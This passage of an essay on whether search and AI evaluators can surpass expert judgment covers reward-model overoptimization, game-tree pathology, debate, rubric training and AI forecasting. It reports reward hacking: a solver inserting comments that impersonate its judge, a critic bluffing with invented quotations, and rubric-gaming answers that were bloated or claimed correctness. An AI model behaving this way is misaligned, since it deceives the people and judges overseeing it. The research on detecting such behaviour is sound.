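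Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall less severe. When they trained a language model on the scores instead of selecting answers, a penalty on KL divergence from the original policy worked much like stopping training early. It limited the damage, as a high λ does in the three-move example, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

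*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in methods that don't train a separate reward model. It adds that retraining the evaluator on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. This quantity rises only about 40% over that 500-fold range, so collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make an evaluator safe to search against.

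Both experiments defined the right answer as whatever the gold model preferred. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cases where people themselves prefer the wrong answer. In a field without outcome feedback, those cases may be the main problem.

Designers can make selection more cautious. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes several proposals, including a pessimistic rule that doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows. Another, called Best-of-Tails, estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses this to decide how much to trust the highest scores. However, the shape of the distribution alone doesn't show whether an extremely high score belongs to a brilliant strategy or a badly misjudged one.

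### Sampling until a checker accepts

Repeated sampling is attractive when a checker can tell whether an answer is right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that a model could in principle keep generating solutions until one is correct. The share of tasks with at least one correct solution rises predictably with the number of attempts. But if the checker makes mistakes, the accuracy of the answers it accepts has a limit.

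Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers are right, and the checker accepts a share $T$ of the right ones and $F$ of the wrong ones. The accuracy of accepted answers is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula.

More checking can even lower the limit. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of a model's answers are right. The checker always accepts nine tenths of these right answers and always rejects the other tenth. Among the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and pass a single check 75% of the time, while the other 40% pass 5% of the time. One check therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and 56.1% of all accepted answers are right. With a majority vote over a very large number of checks,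 the persuasive wrong answers always pass and the other wrong answers never do, so the checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers and accuracy falls to 50%.

The vote has removed the checker's noise, some of which was useful because it occasionally made the checker reject a persuasive mistake. A vote among people who share a misconception has the same effect.

### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

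The examples so far concern the number of options. A planner can also look further ahead, as a chess player does when she considers her opponent's reply and her answer to it. In the standard method, *minimax*, a program scores the position at the end of every sequence of moves it examines, then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the option that is best for them at each turn.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that deeper search leads to worse choices in infinitely many games unless it reaches the end of the game, although most researchers had assumed it would improve them. As the search gets deeper in these games, all the available moves become more likely to receive the same value, so the program ends up choosing at random.

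Errors can build up during search. Suppose an evaluator mistakes a lost position for a won one 10% of the time. A program choosing between two losing moves will rate its position as won if the evaluator is wrong about either move. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 19%, and with ten losing moves it is 65%. Each further level of search gives the program more chances to select a mistaken estimate and pass it back as the value of the position.

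The result depends on how similar neighbouring positions are. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compared two versions of a game in which players take turns dividing a board and keeping only one part, until a single square decides the winner. In one version, the squares are independent of one another. In the other, a position's strength builds up gradually over the moves that lead to it, so neighbouring positions tend to be similar. The evaluator counts the remaining squares that favour the player. The table shows how often this count led to the right choice between a winning and a losing move in games with seven moves and five options per move.

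| Moves searched | Independent positions | Similar neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

When positions were independent, each extra move of search made the choice closer to random, until the search got within one move of the end and became perfect. When there were only two options per move, deeper search helped in both versions.

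Nau also reports two results by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For one class of games, search avoids this pathology only if the evaluator's error falls by more than half with each extra level of search. But if some lines of play end early, at random points throughout the game, the pathology disappears. A search that reaches these endings gets some exact values.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside artificial games. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that the problem came from unrealistic assumptions about evaluators, and that modelling their errors correctly is enough to remove it. But *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that deeper search sometimes made choices worse in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. The puzzle has no opponent, so the problem is not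 limited to contests. It was worst in games with many options per move, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluator with only a few possible scores. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau) argues that every game either player could win should have some sections where deeper search makes choices worse.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found the same problem in a more modern method, which the Go program AlphaGo used. This method repeatedly follows a line of play, estimates the position it reaches and averages that estimate into the value of every earlier move in the line. They built games in which they could set how often a move other than the best one throws away a win. More search made choices worse at all the other settings they tried when such moves always threw away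 the win, but the problem almost disappeared when they did so half the time.

A ten-year strategy has many options at each step, and people often rate plans only coarsely, as promising or unpromising for example. Both would make deep search riskier. But similar strategies usually have similar prospects, and a director who funds a poor programme can often change course. Looking a few steps ahead would probably help her, but the theory doesn't guarantee that looking ten years ahead would help more.

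### How Deep Blue overcame a mediocre evaluator

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with an evaluator that people had largely built by hand. The evaluator recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, and used adjustable weights to set their importance (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). Kasparov could almost certainly judge a position at a glance better than the evaluator could. But Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions per second during the match. In three minutes, it could look about 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and further in lines where one side had to respond to threats.

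Because the program had the exact rules, search could replace a hard judgment with an easier one. Suppose an evaluator gives a high score to a move that captures a pawn and doesn't account for the capturing queen being trapped later. Eight moves later the queen is gone, and even a crude evaluator scores a queen above a pawn, so the program only has to apply the rules correctly to find that the capture was a mistake. The program needs no evaluator for a line that ends in checkmate.

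Chess also avoids most of the conditions for pathology. Positions one move apart are often similar, a score built from thousands of features can take many different values, and some lines end early. Nau noted in 1980 that deeper search did not seem to make chess or checkers programs worse.

Deep Blue is good evidence that a planner can surpass the people whose judgments went into its evaluator. Silver and Sutton's claim that human prejudgement usually creates an impenetrable ceiling seems too strong for fields with exact rules and definite endings.

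But outcome feedback did influence Deep Blue's evaluator. An earlier version of the machine lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team then decided the machine's search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluator, adding features to fix specific problems they had seen in those games and in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also more than doubled the number of chess chips. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, a narrow result over only six games.

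A few parts of a research plan work like chess. A planner can add up the budget and find that the money runs out in year four, or notice that one project needs the results of another that finishes later. It can catch these mistakes without good taste in research. It can't work out in the same way whether the field will care about the results in ten years, because there are no fixed rules for what happens next and no definite end point, like checkmate, that settles the question.

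### When the simulator is learned too

If the planner learns its simulator from data, looking ahead introduces new errors. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets all 12 steps of a sequence right only 54% of the time, if its errors are independent. The planner may then be evaluating a situation that would never occur. Picking the highest-scoring plan makes this worse, because a plan that depends on a mistake in the simulator can score higher than any plan that would really work.

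A robot-control system called SAILOR shows that search can still help under these conditions. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) gave it human demonstrations of 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or using a tool. They trained an imitation policy on these demonstrations to produce short sequences of movements. Such policies often fail after a small mistake because the demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from one.

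SAILOR uses a learned simulator and a learned evaluator to find a recovery. The imitation policy proposes a plan of eight steps, and the planner generates many slightly altered versions of it. The simulator predicts where each version would lead, and the evaluator scores the predicted situations by how much they resemble those in the expert's demonstrations. A separate value function estimates the value of what would follow the last step. SAILOR carries out the first step of the best plan, then plans again from the resulting situation.

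SAILOR beat the imitation policy on all 12 tasks when both had the same demonstrations. On the tasks where Jain and colleagues gave the imitation policy five to ten times as many, it still did worse than SAILOR, and its performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. Later, *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* applied similar methods to driving, and *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applied them to robots that learn by observing demonstrations.

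Jain and colleagues also checked whether more search would exploit errors in the evaluator. During training, SAILOR considered 256 candidates each time it improved its plan. Performance did not fall when they raised the number to about 2,000. This is encouraging, but it is far fewer than the up to 60,000 candidates Gao and colleagues tested with best-of-N.

Several features of the design probably helped. The planner made only small changes to what the imitation policy proposed, so it stayed near situations that the simulator had been trained on. Five versions of the value function scored each plan's end point, and the planner lowered the score when they disagreed. SAILOR also attempted the tasks throughout its training and used the results to update its simulator and evaluator. It didn't need labels for whether the attempts had succeeded, but it did record what its actions led to. A research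 institute can't improve its model of the field in the same way, because it can't try out a ten-year strategy hundreds of times.

SAILOR's goal was to match the expert. Its evaluator rewards situations that look like the expert's, so it cannot recognise a result better than any the expert achieved. Matching the expert is enough for a robot that keeps dropping things a person can easily pick up. To improve on a good research director, a planner would need scores that could identify a better strategy than any she has chosen.

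## Can rubrics, criticism and debate supply better scores than a lone judge?

People might be able to supply such scores, because they often recognise a better option than any they would have thought of. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that a model could learn to evaluate results about as well as people do, and that an agent trained on its scores could outperform people at producing good results. This would happen if people are better at evaluating results than at producing them, which Shah considers plausible. How much it helps depends on the generation-evaluation gap, the difference between how well someone can recognise a good answer and how well they can produce one.

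Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap in a way that researchers can measure:

$$\text{gap}(N) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(y_{\text{chosen}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(y)\big].$$

Here $y$ is a single answer from a model, $y_{\text{chosen}}$ is the one the same model prefers out of $N$ answers, and $Q$ is quality. They tested this on short stories, with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, measuring quality. The stories a model chose from its own drafts beat its single attempts in more than half of comparisons. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

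This test is easy to pass, though, because when scores are merely noisy, any evaluator whose scores correlate with quality at all has a gap above zero. A gap among ordinary answers also doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will stay reliable when search finds unusual ones.

### Where a good answer is easy to recognise

The gap between finding a solution and checking it is widest for formal proofs. A mathematician can spend years looking for a proof that a computer checks in minutes. Solutions written in ordinary language are harder to check, because the reader has to notice what is missing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined AI solutions that used a shortcut to reach the right answer to difficult science problems. It reports that AI judges tend to miss these shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

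Computer code is somewhere in between. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), a small model tried to fix bugs in real software. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and eight attempts included a correct fix for 79.0%. A selector then criticised the fixes and compared them in pairs, without seeing the tests that decided whether they worked. Its choices solved 76.4% of the tasks, capturing 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

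The selector did much worse with fixes from another model. With little information about the surrounding code, it picked the better of two fixes about 54% of the time and captured 24% of the possible gain. With more of the code, these figures rose to 59% and 40%. The candidate fixes were the same, so the improvement came entirely from the extra code. For a ten-year strategy, much of the equivalent information doesn't exist yet when the choice is made.

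Some parts of a business plan are easier to check than others. An accountant who couldn't invent a business can still discover in an afternoon that a plan leaves out payroll taxes or needs more customers than the town has. But choosing among the plans that pass these checks requires predicting what customers and competitors will do, which the founders also had to predict. Experienced investors may predict this better, but they learned partly by watching companies succeed and fail.

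Judging a forecast of war is almost as hard as making one. Anyone can list the whole percentages from 0 to 100, and the list is certain to include the best forecast, but a person who could pick it out would already be able to forecast the war. An evaluator can still catch some bad forecasts by checking the reasoning behind them, for example by noticing that one ignores a troop movement. But a forecast without any such mistake can still be far too high.

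The most important parts of a ten-year strategy are more like the forecast of war than the proof, so a copy of one director's judgment probably won't be enough, and the evaluator itself has to improve.

### Assembling many small judgments

Someone who can't judge a whole strategy may still be able to judge small pieces of it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduces a training method based on this idea, called iterated amplification. One of the paper's examples is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, where each observation of the long-term results would take ten years.

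A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs less, which serves more people and what could go wrong. Copies of an AI model answer these, and the person combines the answers into a verdict. The model then learns to predict that verdict directly from the original question. At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person can answer without help. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person doesn't have to do it every time.

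If each question splits into three, an answer can draw on 243 (3⁵) small judgments after five rounds, even though the trained model gives it in one step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification, because the model copies the combined answer. The model inherits the person's mistakes, but it has no incentive to look for answers that exploit them, because it isn't rewarded for impressing a judge.

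Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model must work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. To find where an item ends up after 40 steps, a program standing in for the person asks where it will be after 20, then asks the same question from that point. The model learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

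The method needed correct answers only to basic questions, such as where the rule sends one item, and not to hard ones. The program always received those basic answers. A director who asks whether a material will be cheap in 2032 has no guarantee of a correct answer.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same idea to addition, computer commands, programming and multi-step factual questions. In one task, a model must find the longest run of a repeated character in a string. Before training on assembled answers, the model got 98% to 100% right at the short lengths it had learned, but only 54.2% at lengths from 11 to 83. When a long string is split into blocks of ten or fewer characters, the model nearly always gets each block right, and a fixed rule assembles the answers. The rule has to account for runs that cross blocks, or the assembled answer can be wrong even when the answer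 for every block is right.

Other recent systems learn to split tasks themselves. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained agents to delegate parts of a task to copies of themselves. These agents outperformed a single trained agent that had up to 25 attempts at each task and got credit if any succeeded. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) also trains the model to evaluate the parts, and reports that its reward for good delegation helps most when the parts depend on one another. That reward still requires tasks whose results can be verified.

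Some judgments may not split into smaller questions at all. A researcher's sense that a field is about to open up might come from hundreds of half-remembered conversations and failed experiments that she can't turn into questions for someone else. Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting the question doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one, the model can learn from their answer and the process can continue. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies of a model don't have to deal with.

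This reply is convincing for estimates of cost or capacity, but weaker for the final decision about how much each consideration matters. If the person gives too much weight to cost, each new model will learn to do the same, and so will the copies that help to train the next one. Organisations also get outcome feedback, because they find out whether their bridges stand and their products sell. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles don't test whether people can split up real problems well.

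### Adding a critic

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, each responding to the other's claims, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each system should learn to find flaws in the other's case and avoid claims it can't defend.

The judge's task becomes easier if a critic can locate the mistake. Suppose the argument for a strategy has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. If a critic identifies the step, the judge only has to check that one.

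Debate can help people who start with a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people one true and one false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the statements in three short rounds. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single AI adviser, who might be defending either statement, left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The correct answers were known, so the increase shows that debate improved people's judgments. However, their accuracy only rose from below the 50% expected from guessing to slightly above it, which is still far from expert judgment.

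A skilled debater might also persuade a judge of something false. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the right person.

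Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical trick would probably have less effect. But training would favour the tricks that work. A better defence of debate is that the opponent in this study could not respond to the tricks, because its speeches stayed the same when the other side started using them. A trained opponent could learn to point them out.

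Critics help AI judges only some of the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model solved programming problems and grid puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, debate beat one-sided advocacy by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two.

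Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. It helped mainly by leading judges to approve fewer wrong solutions. A single critique provided most of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. This suggests that a director should get an independent critique of each plan before arranging anything more elaborate. But Elasky and colleagues could tell which critics were better than the judge because they had the correct answers, whereas a director assessing ten-year strategies would have to guess.

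### Training against a judge with a critic

Staying useful is harder for a critic when a model trains for a long time to win the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not in this training.

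| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge model solved only 66.7% of these problems itself, and both models it trained did better. This is good evidence for the argument by Shah, a co-author of the paper, that an evaluator can train a model to outperform it without any outcome feedback at that stage. However, Kenton and colleagues had chosen a model with more underlying ability than the judge, so the training may have mostly brought out skills the model was already close to having.

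The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, but it also kept accuracy near that peak as training continued. With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The critic's stabilizing effect matters a great deal in a field without outcome feedback, because nobody would know when to stop training.

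Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words because, without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with false objections.

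A dishonest debater could also make an argument so tangled that an honest opponent can tell it is wrong but can't find the flaw. Theorists have proposed a format in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The second side can then express doubt without locating the mistake. None of these experiments used that format. Weak judges may also benefit from a more cooperative approach. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step. This helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but made two stronger judges slightly worse.

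### When the judges share a mistake

A jury can correct one judge's mistakes if the others don't make them too. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote of several people raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges. No jury of AI models improved significantly, even with more members.

AI judges often err in the same direction. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small models it tested were approvals of wrong answers. Adding more judges with this tendency would make the jury's verdicts more consistent but would not correct the bias toward approval.

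The natural remedy is to use judges that differ from one another. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached better collective judgments through discussion than by combining their separate answers. Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the panel consisted of copies of one model, but did the reverse in mixed panels.

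But models from different companies can still miss the same problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* had three models look for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions. Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, and Gemini and Claude agreed closely on which solutions to flag. Their agreement doesn't show whether both were right or both missed the same shortcuts.

### Scoring against written criteria

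Experts can also write down what they are looking for. In rubric-based training, they list criteria for a good answer and give each one a weight. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The experts do their work once, and anyone can see why an answer scored badly.

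Rubrics also give partial credit, which helps when success is rare. A common training method generates several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts at a question, all eight will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If only complete success earns a reward, the model then learns nothing from that question. A rubric can still score the best of the eight failures above the others, which gives the model a difference to learn from.

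Three rubric papers from autumn 2026 tested their results in very different ways.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026) reports that a team at the investment company Vanguard turned experts' comments on about 100 examples into a rubric for scoring rewritten search queries. The team then trained a small model on a mixture of rubric scores and automatic checks of whether the search had found the answer.

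In November, Motwani and colleagues reported training a model to write fiction, with a frozen copy of the original model as its judge. The judge compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. In early tests with a single criterion, stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell. So the team added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half the total weight. They also used the method for health advice.

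The third paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), trained models to give medical advice, then tested them on physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

| Experiment | Result | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, search | Found the answer in the top three results: 71.9% before, 74.0% after | Known answers |
| Motwani and colleagues, fiction | Preferred to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time | Three professional annotators |
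| Motwani and colleagues, health advice | Score on physician-validated criteria up 25.4% | AI judge |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical advice | Score on physicians' criteria: 54.1 before, 26.0 after | AI judge |

The search result is the most firmly established but the least relevant to fields without outcome feedback. Bansal and colleagues used general-knowledge questions with known answers, which supplied part of the reward, although they call the domain non-verifiable. Training on the automatic checks alone produced no improvement in the top three results. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of expert judgment can add to outcome feedback, but not that it can replace it.

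The fiction result is better evidence for the hopeful argument. The model improved by using its own ability to recognise good stories, with no stronger teacher and no new human ratings. Readers' enjoyment is also a large part of what fiction is for, so their preference is close to the outcome itself. But the stories only had to beat those of a model with 4 billion parameters, not a professional writer's.

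### Answers written to the rubric

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell by half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

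The weighted sum encouraged this because an answer could make up for a missing decision with easy points. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets all of them. Suppose a model meets a hard criterion 20% of the time and two easy ones 90% of the time. With equal weights, improving on any of the three by 10 percentage points adds 3.3 points to the average reward. If the criteria are independent and an answer must meet all three to get credit, the same improvement adds 8.1 points for the hard criterion and 1.8 for an easy one. Grouping the criteria and adding a clause to each group that names a disqualifying mistake raised the score on the physicians' criteria from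 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

Motwani and colleagues got a large improvement on health advice with the same base model and a similar test, but they built their criteria from the test's own rubrics, whereas the other team kept the physicians' criteria out of training. A model can probably improve on the kinds of criteria it trains on while getting worse on equally sensible ones missing from its training.

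Both health results also rely on AI judges, which can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared science answers from before and after rubric training, without seeing a rubric. One preferred the answers from before training 1.2% of the time, and the other preferred them 90.3% of the time.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Gaming occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays level or falls. For example, *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could earn high scores by merely claiming to be correct. Scores fell when the judge had to quote the text that met each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria during training so the model can't adapt to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor*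 (2026) tries to fix the rubric's faults before training. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) rebalances the criteria when some qualities decline during training.

These repairs are sensible, but without known answers to check against, it is hard to tell how well they work. *Rubric Dropout* looks for gaming by checking whether the training judge's scores rise faster than those of a stronger judge, though it acknowledges that the stronger judge's scores are not ground truth. If a model learns to exploit a weakness both judges share, both scores will rise together and the check will miss the gaming.

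A rubric can also leave out something that all the experts have overlooked. The physician who spread typhoid by feeling his patients' tongues might have written a rubric that rewarded examining the tongue thoroughly and didn't mention hand-washing. A written rubric at least lets other people see what is missing. A critic who knew how typhoid spreads could have added hand-washing, but that knowledge came from tracing real outbreaks.

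## What do forecasting results show about slow and sparse feedback?

People who forecast world events also get feedback from real outcomes, but slowly and one case at a time. Someone who says in January that a government has a 30% chance of falling by June waits months for a single result, which is weak evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. Even experts are often wrong, but after a few hundred questions it becomes fairly clear who is more accurate. Forecasting is the best available test of whether a machine can beat experts when feedback is slow, because researchers eventually get an answer.

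Tetlock's early study made forecasting look hopeless. In later tournaments, he and his colleagues found that some people, whom they called superforecasters, consistently did better than others, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. AI systems now compete against superforecasters and the professional forecasters who work for the prediction site Metaculus.

### Keeping score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term is zero only if the forecaster gives the true chance, so she can't improve her expected score by exaggerating. The second term comes from chance in the outcome, and even a perfect forecaster can't remove it.

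Suppose two people forecast events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score (squared error) is only 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. A director who makes two or three strategic choices in a career could not tell from the outcomes which forecaster was better.

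### What an AI forecaster does

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a *scaffold*, a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes one of the strongest, Cassi AI's system, which writes sub-questions and search queries, collects recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

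Metaculus gives its own bots a simpler procedure. The model reads a summary of the news, then notes how much time is left and what the answer will be if nothing changes. It then describes one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, and gives a probability.

Many systems finish with a statistical correction. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers to questions with known answers, then multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by the first number and adds the second. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

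These forecasting systems only loosely resemble search on top of imitation. The underlying model was first trained to predict human writing, and the scaffold generates several candidate forecasts, but it usually averages or reconciles them instead of keeping the one with the highest score. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from better evidence and less noise. Averaging also avoids the optimizer's curse, but a planner choosing a strategy can't avoid it this way, because there is no sensible average of building a laboratory and closing one.

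In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that speed may explain much of AI systems' progress in forecasting. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now argues that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This advantage would be smaller for a ten-year strategy, where much of the relevant information doesn't exist yet.

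### Close to the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which forecasters give probabilities for future events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites ("market questions"). A program generates the other half from sources such as economic statistics and conflict records ("dataset questions").

In July 2026, the institute judged that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, a first for an AI system. In a test of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore can't distinguish these systems from the superforecasters, but they don't show equal accuracy either. On dataset questions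 alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results, but looking up a lot of data helps on those questions, and machines do that very well.

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professionals and ten leading bots answer the same questions. It combines each group's answers into a team forecast. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each season.

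| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, one point means the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome differed by roughly 1%. A 20-point deficit means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did. By summer 2026, the difference was a quarter of one percent.

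The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The p-value also implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The bots could be slightly worse or slightly better than the professionals, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

This comparison is demanding because the bots had to match a pooled panel of experts. Individual professionals still generally did better than individual bots, and four of the ten beat every bot. Adding more bots to a team didn't always help either. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the weaker bots added more error than they cancelled.

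Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Both contests provide good evidence that AI forecasters equal the best people. There is less evidence that they beat them, although AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, another Metaculus competition, when de Neufville wrote in August.

### The dispute over parity

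Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the institute's claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered once and worked largely alone. Normally they discuss questions and update their forecasts, and teams that do so are more accurate than individuals. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

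Bots and professionals performed nearly equally on Metaculus, where they answered the same questions in the same season. This makes it less likely that ForecastBench's result is only an artefact of an old human baseline.

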